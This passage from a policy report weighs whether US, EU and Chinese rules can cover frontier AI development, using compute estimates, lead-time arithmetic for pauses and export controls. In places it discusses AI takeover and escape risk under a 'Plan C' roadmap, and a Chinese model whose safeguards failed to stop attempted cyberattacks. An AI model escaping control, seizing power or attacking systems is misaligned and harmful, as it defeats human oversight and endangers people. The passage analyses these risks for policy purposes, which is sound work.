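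Epoch based these shares largely on customs records. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade data can show where they go next. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models, so its share of computing power is much lower.

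China's share could well be higher than 10 percent. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. An older Epoch AI count, which added up known computing clusters instead of shipments, put China's share at 15 percent in May 2025. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat such figures for China as lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

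ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) describes two independent estimates of China's computing power, one based on chip supply and the other on what Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though ChinaTalk is confident of that number only to within a factor of ten. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would give China about 16 percent. The comparison is rough because the two figures may be from different dates and the Chinese one includes chips rented abroad.

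A country with only 10 percent of the world's computing power could still build a dangerous system. According to Stanford HAI, the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a tenth of today's total is about what the whole world had two years ago, which was enough for every frontier developer at the time.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. About the same share, 72 percent, is located in the United States, but the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres in other countries, and that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use.

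Chinese developers rent chips too. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November 2026 that about a fifth of China's computing power was in foreign data centres. It put the foreign share of computing power suitable for training the most advanced models at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a similar overall share from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them through foreign cloud services.

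The United States can inspect or shut down data centres on its own territory, and it can give orders to American companies that own chips elsewhere. The state laws make almost no use of these powers. California's failed bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, but CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. If a foreign company rented enough chips in Virginia to train a frontier model, these laws would not require the data centre's owner to tell anyone.

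Shares of computing power are also a poor guide to shares of frontier development. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading laboratories. Companies use much of it for other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements to show. A narrower measure is the computing power used to train notable models. The commentator Dror Poleg found in a chart of Epoch's estimates up to August 2026 that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. These two governments could therefore cover almost the whole frontier if both had suitable rules.

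### Who exceeds the legal threshold

In May 2026, only three models had public estimates of training compute above the American laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS lists them as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both developers are American.

| Developer | Country | Record on Epoch's index since March 2023? | A leading model by June 2026, with its score | Public estimate above 10^26 operations? |
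|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Yes, GPT-4.5 |
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 | No |
| Google | United States | Yes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 155.1 | No |
| Meta | United States | No | Muse Spark, 154.6 | No |
| xAI | United States | No | Grok 4.3 Beta, 148.9 | Yes, Grok 3 and Grok 4 |
| Alibaba | China | No | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.2 | No |
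| Z.ai | China | No | GLM-5.2, 152.7 | No |
| Moonshot AI | China | No | Kimi K2.6, 151.4 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 149.7 | No |

The list is almost certainly too short. Most leading American models have no public estimate, so a "no" in the last column often means only that outsiders don't know. The companies know how much computing power they used, and the laws apply whether or not anyone has published a figure.

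Some very capable models may still fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, though it calls this figure speculative. If it is right, GPT-5, the most capable public model of August 2025, used too little training compute to count as a frontier model under SB 53. OpenAI would remain a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5.

The estimates for Chinese models are much lower. Epoch puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about a seventh of the American threshold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Both companies are based in Hangzhou, and even if California could enforce its law there, these models would be too small for it to apply. The newest models from Alibaba and Z.ai have no estimate, so they could be larger.

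### How far the laws reach

Whether SB 53 applies to a developer depends on what it has trained, wherever its headquarters are. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is based in Texas and has the world's largest AI data centre in Tennessee, but it offers its Grok models to Californians, so California has a good case for applying its law. A Californian court can hear a case only if the company has enough connection with the state, and the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business that takes place entirely elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. That precedent helps with companies that sell in California, but is much less useful against a foreign developer that sells nothing there and puts its model's weights online for anyone to download.

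A company keeps its duties under SB 53 if it trains a model in an overseas data centre, because the law counts operations wherever they happen. But training abroad could make the law harder to enforce. Californian officials cannot search a building in another country, and a company might argue that a foreign subsidiary was the real developer. The EU avoids part of this problem by regulating any model a company places on the European market, wherever it was trained. Companies from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

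Models that a company uses only internally are a larger gap, because the public sees no report on them. An American company that used a model only in its American offices would probably fall outside the EU's rules, since it would not be offering the model in Europe. This gap matters a great deal if timelines are short, because a system that automates AI research could be most valuable, and most dangerous, while its developer is still keeping it secret.

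The rules mostly don't cover government projects. American states cannot regulate the federal government's own work, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's Interim Measures cover services to the public, so they would not apply to a model that the Chinese military built for itself.

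This gap may still be small. Chatham House says private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, except in China's state-directed laboratories. But a government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage would have a strong motive to start its own project or take over a private one. If it did, the current laws would cover much less frontier development just as the danger was rising.

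### Why coverage shrinks over time

Rules that cover today's leading developers may also miss others who could build a dangerous system later. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, so over time more companies can afford to reach it.

Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast this happens. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 with about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026 with about 9.7 × 10^24. The computing power needed for nearly the same score fell about sevenfold in eight and a half months. If it kept falling at that rate, a capability that first took 10^27 operations would need fewer than 10^26 after about ten months, and new developers could reach it without crossing the American threshold.

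One pair of models doesn't establish a trend, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be far off. The result also depends heavily on which models are compared. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 had in July 2025 with about 86 times less computing power. Some of that difference probably arose because xAI had used an unusually large amount for Grok 4's score. Stanford HAI reports that the small model OLMo 3.1 Think matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though not all, with almost 90 times fewer parameters. However, the number of parameters is not the same as the cost of training.

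These comparisons may also make catching up look easier than it is. They count the operations used to train a model but leave out most of the earlier experiments. CSIS mentions that DeepSeek's R1 reportedly cost only $6 million to train, while the total cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. A company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers also benefits from computing power that somebody else paid for. Two models with the same benchmark score may not be equally good at designing a pathogen or evading control.

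Legislators have known about this problem for some time. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if developers behind the frontier came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped the clause. They could restore it or lower the threshold. Either change would help with small developers in California but would do little about those abroad.

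In the previous chapter's invented example, two foreign developers left a total risk of 19 percent even when every home developer was perfectly safe. If four more foreign developers reached the same capability, each with the same risk as either of the first two, the total would be about 47 percent, even though the home country's rules worked as well as before.

Supporters of national rules can answer that the first developers to reach a dangerous capability matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set every record since 2023, so one of them would probably reach such a capability first. If the catastrophe came from the first system able to improve itself, before others could copy it, rules for these three companies might cover most of the risk. But the rules would have to apply before release and stop the company from going ahead, which the present transparency rules do not do.

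Some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, spread as more people get the technology. Rules that cover only the leading developers mainly delay these dangers. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how soon others reach the same capability and on what the leading developers and their governments do in the meantime.

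## How long is the lead over foreign rivals, and could it pay for caution?

Recent estimates put Chinese AI models about four to nine months behind American ones, depending on what the researchers compare. If that lead is real, the United States could slow its companies for a few months, use the time to make their systems safer, and still be ahead. A strict national rule could then reduce the danger without any promise from China.

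### What the estimates compare

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated by then.

CAISI gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes the model solves the task with probability *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ* is an S-shaped function that equals 50 percent when ability and difficulty are equal. It finds the abilities that best fit the test results, then checks when American models reached the Chinese model's level. On its scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

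The gap varies a lot from one test to another:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Expert-level science (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
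| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a sample |

DeepSeek's own report, based on tests the company selected, suggests that V4 Pro is about as good as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them use tasks that developers can't easily train for, so its estimate is probably the better guide to what the model can do on unfamiliar work.

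The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* is more sceptical. It suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and cites an independent index from Artificial Analysis, in which the gap has stayed roughly constant instead of widening. But this disagreement is about the trend, and a constant gap would still give the United States some time for caution.

Epoch AI estimated a four-month gap between open-weight and closed models. This is different from the gap between China and the United States, though the two are easy to confuse because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But OpenAI and Google have also published open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed.

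Epoch estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the world's best model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. It counted the two as level if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulated versions of the data. That standard is generous to open models, and the average gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher central estimate.

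Even six months may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch's four-month estimate by that factor would give nearly eight months. This is close to CAISI's figure, but the match could be a coincidence because the two studies compare different groups. The analysis also mentions that some outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the models look weaker on private tests and exaggerate the gap.

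The lead in hacking is particularly relevant to catastrophic risk. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models against American closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute warns that these results don't carry over to other abilities.

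They also don't show how quickly Chinese developers will match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A later test suggests that this may take a while. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Kimi K3 was asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

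But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The evaluators did not estimate from these results how many months the lead is. The results are preliminary and come from few tests, so they are consistent with both a comfortable lead and a shrinking one.

The newest estimates are somewhat longer. In a late November article for Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) says that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. All these figures leave out models that companies have not released, so the real American lead could be longer or shorter than measured.

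### Spending the lead

A leading developer, or all the developers in a leading country, could use their lead to stop making their AI more capable for a while, test what they have, fix what is wrong with it, and resume before a rival overtakes them. In a September 2026 essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Dario Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

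Suppose that a Chinese rival is seven months behind and that American companies pause for six months. If the rival keeps its full speed, it ends the pause one month behind. If half its progress depended on copying new American models, it makes only three months' progress during the pause and ends four months behind. In general, a lead of *L* months shrinks to

*L* − *P* × (1 − *c*)

after a pause of *P* months, where *c* is the share of the rival's progress that stops when there is nothing new to copy.

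The range of measured gaps covers very different outcomes for the same six-month pause:

| Lead before the pause | If the rival keeps full speed | If half its progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Rival leads by 2 months | United States leads by 1 month |
| 7 months | United States leads by 1 month | United States leads by 4 months |
| 9 months | United States leads by 3 months | United States leads by 6 months |

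The last column is probably too optimistic about the early part of a pause, because a rival that is months behind can still learn a lot from the models the leader has already released. A rival seven months behind would end the pause two and a half months behind if copying helped it as much as before for the first three months and then stopped helping.

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises Plan C, a detailed proposal for using a lead. Plan C assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its nearest competitor, American or foreign, and that its leaders are willing to slow down for several months. The plan would also suit an American government that wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible without losing to China or sabotaging Chinese projects. Such a government would be in a similar position to a country that regulates alone.

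Under Plan C, the company keeps building even after it becomes worried, until its AI could, if properly trained and trustworthy, take over both AI research and the continuing work on safety. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. A month of pause achieves more at this later stage because more capable AI can do more of the safety research. Once the company is satisfied, it hands management of further development to the AI, with some of the lead left over so that the AI doesn't have to rush either.

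This timing makes sense only if the risk before the pause is fairly low, because the months saved would be useless to a company that had already lost control of its AI. The roadmap accepts some of this risk to gain more time at the later stage, but recommends pausing earlier if the company has an unusually large lead. Its two authors are not confident that even a well-run Plan C would work. They call an AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome", because a few months may not be enough to make such systems safe, and they expect real companies to behave less sensibly than the plan recommends.

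Plan C is one of several plans that assume different amounts of time and political will. In Plan D, the company may keep training more capable systems whatever its safety team wants. Plan B can include sabotage of rival projects. At the other extreme, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not forecast, a Plan A in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That joint action adds ten years, while a leader acting under Plan C has at most twelve months to use.

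A pause also leaves the rival's AI as dangerous as before. If the leader discovers a cheap way to make AI safe, others might adopt it voluntarily, but if the method is expensive or slow, a rival in a hurry has a strong reason to skip it. The leader must then stay ahead indefinitely or stop the rival. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger American lead, reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and so is not neutral, but UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

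The roadmap considers a more radical option, in which a company pauses permanently, lets rivals overtake it, and puts all its resources into safety research that it gives to whoever leads next. This would show governments that the company meant its warnings. But chief executives would strongly resist it, and the new leader might not use the research. A government would presumably be even more reluctant to let a foreign adversary overtake it.

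AI companies have little practical experience with using a lead to make time for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in August and September 2026, which shows that leading companies will sometimes stop. But the pauses were partial and too short to test whether a lead allows enough time for caution. Estimates of the gap differ by several months, so a loss of a few weeks would not show up in them. A Chinese model released during the pauses would probably have been in development before they began, so its release would be weak evidence of how rivals respond when a leader slows down.

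### The nearest rival is at home

A company that slows down alone has far less time than the gap with China suggests. A record on Epoch AI's index typically lasts about seven weeks. In Epoch's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark were within just over four points of one another, while the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models was eight points.

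If only one of these companies paused for six months, another American company would probably overtake it within two months. The company that paused would lose customers and influence, and the most dangerous work would continue at other American companies. Its executives know this, which makes a long voluntary pause unlikely even if they are worried.

A national rule could solve this problem without help from abroad. If a law made all American frontier developers slow down together, none would lose its place to another, and they could use the country's lead of several months instead of the few weeks that any one of them has. This is probably the best argument for a strong domestic rule when there are no international limits. Current state laws don't require such a slowdown. A law that did would have to cover training and internal use as well as public releases, or companies could keep improving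 their models in private and release them the day the slowdown ended.

### Copying, theft and secrecy

The calculation above depends heavily on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese ones. Anthropic attributes the small gap partly to large-scale distillation, along with Chinese researchers' talent and loopholes in export controls. Both have reasons to stress the problem, because the committee wants to make illicit copying more costly and Anthropic wants to protect its models. But ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would roughly double if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely, which also suggests a large effect.

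Measures against copying affect how long the leader can pause in two opposing ways. They lengthen its lead, but they also make the rival less dependent on the leader, so the rival slows down less when the leader pauses. With a seven-month lead and half the rival's progress dependent on copying, the leader could pause for 14 months before the rival caught up. If the leader first blocked all copying and its lead grew to nine months, it could pause for only nine. The lead would have to grow beyond 14 months to allow a longer pause than before. Blocking distillation therefore doesn't necessarily give the leader more time for caution, though it may still be worthwhile because it keeps dangerous abilities from spreading.

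Theft is a more abrupt danger. If a rival stole the leader's newest model on the first day of a six-month pause, the whole lead would be gone, and the leader could end the pause six months behind. Plan C is especially exposed to theft because it waits until the company has a very powerful model, which thieves would have a strong motive to steal, and then leaves that model on the company's servers for months while people try to make it safe.

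The roadmap points out that bad security can also be a reason to slow down early. If China's progress comes mainly from leaked American models and methods, it will slow when American progress does, and an early slowdown is "basically free". American companies could then move at the speed China would manage by itself, without stopping completely. This depends on strong domestic coordination, since a single company that raced ahead would give foreign rivals more to steal.

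Transparency rules may help a little. Astral Codex Ten called SB 53's requirement on the security of model weights the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books in 2025. Better security protects the lead by keeping foreign spies out, and it improves safety by making it harder for an AI to escape. But a company could describe and follow its own security plan, as the law requires, and still be unable to withstand an attack by a state.

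Secrecy makes a long pause risky even if nobody steals anything. American officials can test the models Chinese companies publish, but they can't be sure those are China's best. A government that believed it had a seven-month lead, but couldn't rule out a hidden project only three months behind, would have good reason to end a pause early. Chinese officials face the same uncertainty about unreleased American models.

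China may not be trying to overtake the United States. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and have settled for staying a year or two behind while they put AI to use in factories, robots and weapons. If he is right, they might not speed up during an American pause. But he infers this partly from how calmly they seem to accept being behind, and a long pause might persuade them to try for the lead.

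### Using the lead to prepare

A country can also use its lead without slowing down. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025.

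The lead is short, and attacks become cheap once an open-weight model is good enough to carry them out. UK AISI estimated that a long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Four to seven months may be enough to repair many flaws in widely used software, but it is much less likely to be enough for hospitals or water companies that take years to replace old equipment. Protection against engineered pathogens could take longer still, because it may require new vaccines and factories. These preparations also do little about an AI that escapes its developer's control, and the leader faces that danger first because it builds the most advanced systems.

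### How long would be long enough?

Advocates of pacing usually want the United States to lengthen its lead before it slows down. A longer lead would allow a longer pause. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip export controls and stopping distillation.

But Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would feel long enough. People in Washington told Qian that they would accept slower development once America was further ahead, but none could say clearly how far. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models months behind, yet American commentators still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian argues that this fear is based more on selected signs of Chinese strength than on measured capabilities, and that "get ahead first" could therefore become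 a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

Building up a lead before slowing down is risky if timelines are short. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so a government that spent the next two years extending its lead might not begin to slow down until the dangerous systems had already arrived. Speeding up American development is one obvious way to lengthen the lead, but it would also make those systems arrive sooner.

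A law could state in advance how large a lead would trigger a slowdown and how long the slowdown would last. This would make it harder to keep postponing the decision. But companies and officials would have to agree on how to measure the lead, and the choice between CAISI's eight months and a figure like Epoch's four could determine whether a six-month pause would use up the whole lead.

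## Can a country extend its rules beyond its borders?

A government can influence foreign developers that need something from its economy, even without their own governments' consent. It can restrict their access to chips, chip-making tools or rented computing power, or it can set conditions for selling in its market. The United States relies mostly on supply controls and the EU on market conditions. Supply controls limit how much a foreign developer can build but don't require it to be careful. Market conditions can require care, but only from companies that want to sell there.

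### How American law reaches a foreign factory

American export law covers some goods that never enter the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains the main mechanism, the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made entirely abroad with no American parts can still need an American licence if its design, the software used to design it or the equipment used to make it came from the United States.

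Suppose a factory in Taiwan wants to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese company:

1. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, lists chips of that performance as controlled.
2. The factory uses American software or machines, so American law treats the chip as controlled even though it was made in Taiwan.
3. The customer has its headquarters in China, so the factory needs a licence to deliver.
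4. BIS can refuse. If the factory delivers anyway, it risks penalties and a place on the Entity List, a blacklist that requires suppliers to get a licence before they send a company controlled goods.

The blacklist is a serious threat because an advanced chip factory can hardly run without American technology. The United States can therefore enforce its rules in Taiwan without the power to search buildings there.

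In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* applied the same approach to chip-making tools, which largely determine whether China can replace the chips it cannot buy. According to Mondaq, the new rules cover foreign-made tools that contain any American chip, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every tool contains one. Some tools need a licence for any destination in China, and nearly all the others need one for certain blacklisted factories.

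### Chips that Chinese companies rent

For several years, these controls had a large gap. An October 2023 rule stopped exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could therefore apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

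BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. BIS's notice, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, says the rule is meant to ensure that companies cannot get around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The supplier must ask the centre who its customers are and who controls them. If the centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. The rule also covers a customer from another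 country that trains models for a Chinese company.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre must also get a licence if it starts using its existing chips to provide the restricted access. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get one.

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision developers often use for training. At 40 percent of that speed, 750 of them would need over ten years to reach the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, and about a year to match Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A Chinese developer therefore could not train a new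 frontier model quickly at one site below the limit. It might still rent many small, unlinked sites, but these would suit running finished models better than training new ones.

The rule regulates exports and transfers abroad, so it does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems. In the same document, BIS formally withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the weights of advanced models.

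A court might find that BIS has exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The House passed the bill in January 2026, as Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but BIS issued its rule under the existing statute.

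### What have the controls cost China?

Nobody can directly measure how much computing power the controls have denied China, because nobody can observe how much it would have had without them. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites two pieces of indirect evidence. In an analysis of company plans, Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In another study, tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

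The Huawei figures compare two companies rather than two countries, so they leave out other Chinese chip makers and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Huawei's share can also fall while its production grows. Stanford HAI found that the world's total computing power was growing 3.3-fold a year. If Nvidia's output grew at that rate, Huawei's could grow by 65 percent in a year and its share would still halve.

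Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States already had about seven times China's computing power. Raising that to 11 times would cut China's computing power relative to America's by about a third. This would add roughly two to five months to the American lead on Scott Alexander's scale, where a tenfold advantage equals one to two years of progress. ChinaTalk's estimate for the effect of remote access alone is higher, at about six months.

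Chinese developers have several ways to get chips in spite of the controls:

| Route | Estimate | Who gives it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI | The Commerce Department blacklisted seven South-East Asian companies in November 2026 |
| Renting abroad | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents suitable for training the most advanced models | ChinaTalk | The November rule requires licences above its threshold |
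| Approved purchases | Nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved by 11 May 2026 | Lau and colleagues, from licensing records | None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments |
| Chinese production | Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Anthropic | The same analysis expects 2 percent in 2027 |

The approved purchases would undo much of what the controls achieve. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences covering Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. An H200 has about the same raw processing speed as an H100. If all 880,000 approved chips were H200s and all arrived, they would add between a fifth and a third to China's computing power, depending on whether the starting point is the Institute for Progress's estimate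 of 4.6 million H100-equivalents or ChinaTalk's 2.8 million.

Smuggling shows how much the controls depend on enforcement. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was among the companies blacklisted in November. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling before Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. According to the report, the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nvidia has since told some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, a technique that could also help to check compliance with a treaty.

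None of these controls obliges a Chinese developer to test a model or publish a safety plan, and they restrict cautious and reckless developers alike. In principle, a government could use licences to demand caution. BIS (2026) already made H200 sales conditional on the buyer having sufficient security procedures, and it could require safety tests as well. But such a condition works only if the developer wants the chips enough to accept it and the government would cut off supplies if the developer broke it.

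### What the EU can demand from foreign developers

The EU can impose safety duties more directly, because its AI Act also binds foreign providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. A free model can also count as placed on the market if the provider supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documents for the authorities and answers their questions. Providers of some open-weight models are exempt, unless the models pose a systemic risk. A company with European customers or assets has a strong reason to comply, because it could be fined or lose access to the market.

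European duties can also make a product safer elsewhere. Developers usually train one model for customers worldwide, so a flaw that a company finds and fixes because of the Act is likely to disappear everywhere. The EU has this influence even if no other government copies its law.

The EU has much less influence over a developer that doesn't sell in Europe. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research and development on a model that never reaches the market. A Chinese company could offer its most capable system only to domestic customers, or an American one could use a system only for its own research, and neither would need a European representative. If a foreign developer without European assets published a dangerous model's weights online, the Act might legally apply, but the EU could not recall the copies.

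Short timelines make this weakness worse. European sales matter a lot to a company that earns its money from chatbots, but they would matter much less if the company had built a system that could automate AI research and expected it to be worth far more than its current business. A government with such a system might not care about European sales at all.

### The June order against Anthropic

Export controls can also cover a model itself. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

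The department took this step after Amazon and other companies warned that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. The facts are disputed. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the letter was not public and that Anthropic said other models could already do the same things. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it.

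Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both were unusual grounds for this order, because Commerce had not previously treated access to a model as an export, and the second ground concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from all countries.

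On 26 June, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and allowed foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic to use it. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

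*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to maintain such a restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the commerce secretary said he had lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in its models. The order may have worked if its aim was to get better safeguards.

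The order shows that export law can act as a fast domestic safety rule. In an afternoon, the government did something that no state transparency law allows, but without a published standard that other companies could follow. The order had much less effect on foreign developers, who could no longer learn directly from these two models but could keep building their own.

### Do controls buy time or provoke rivals?

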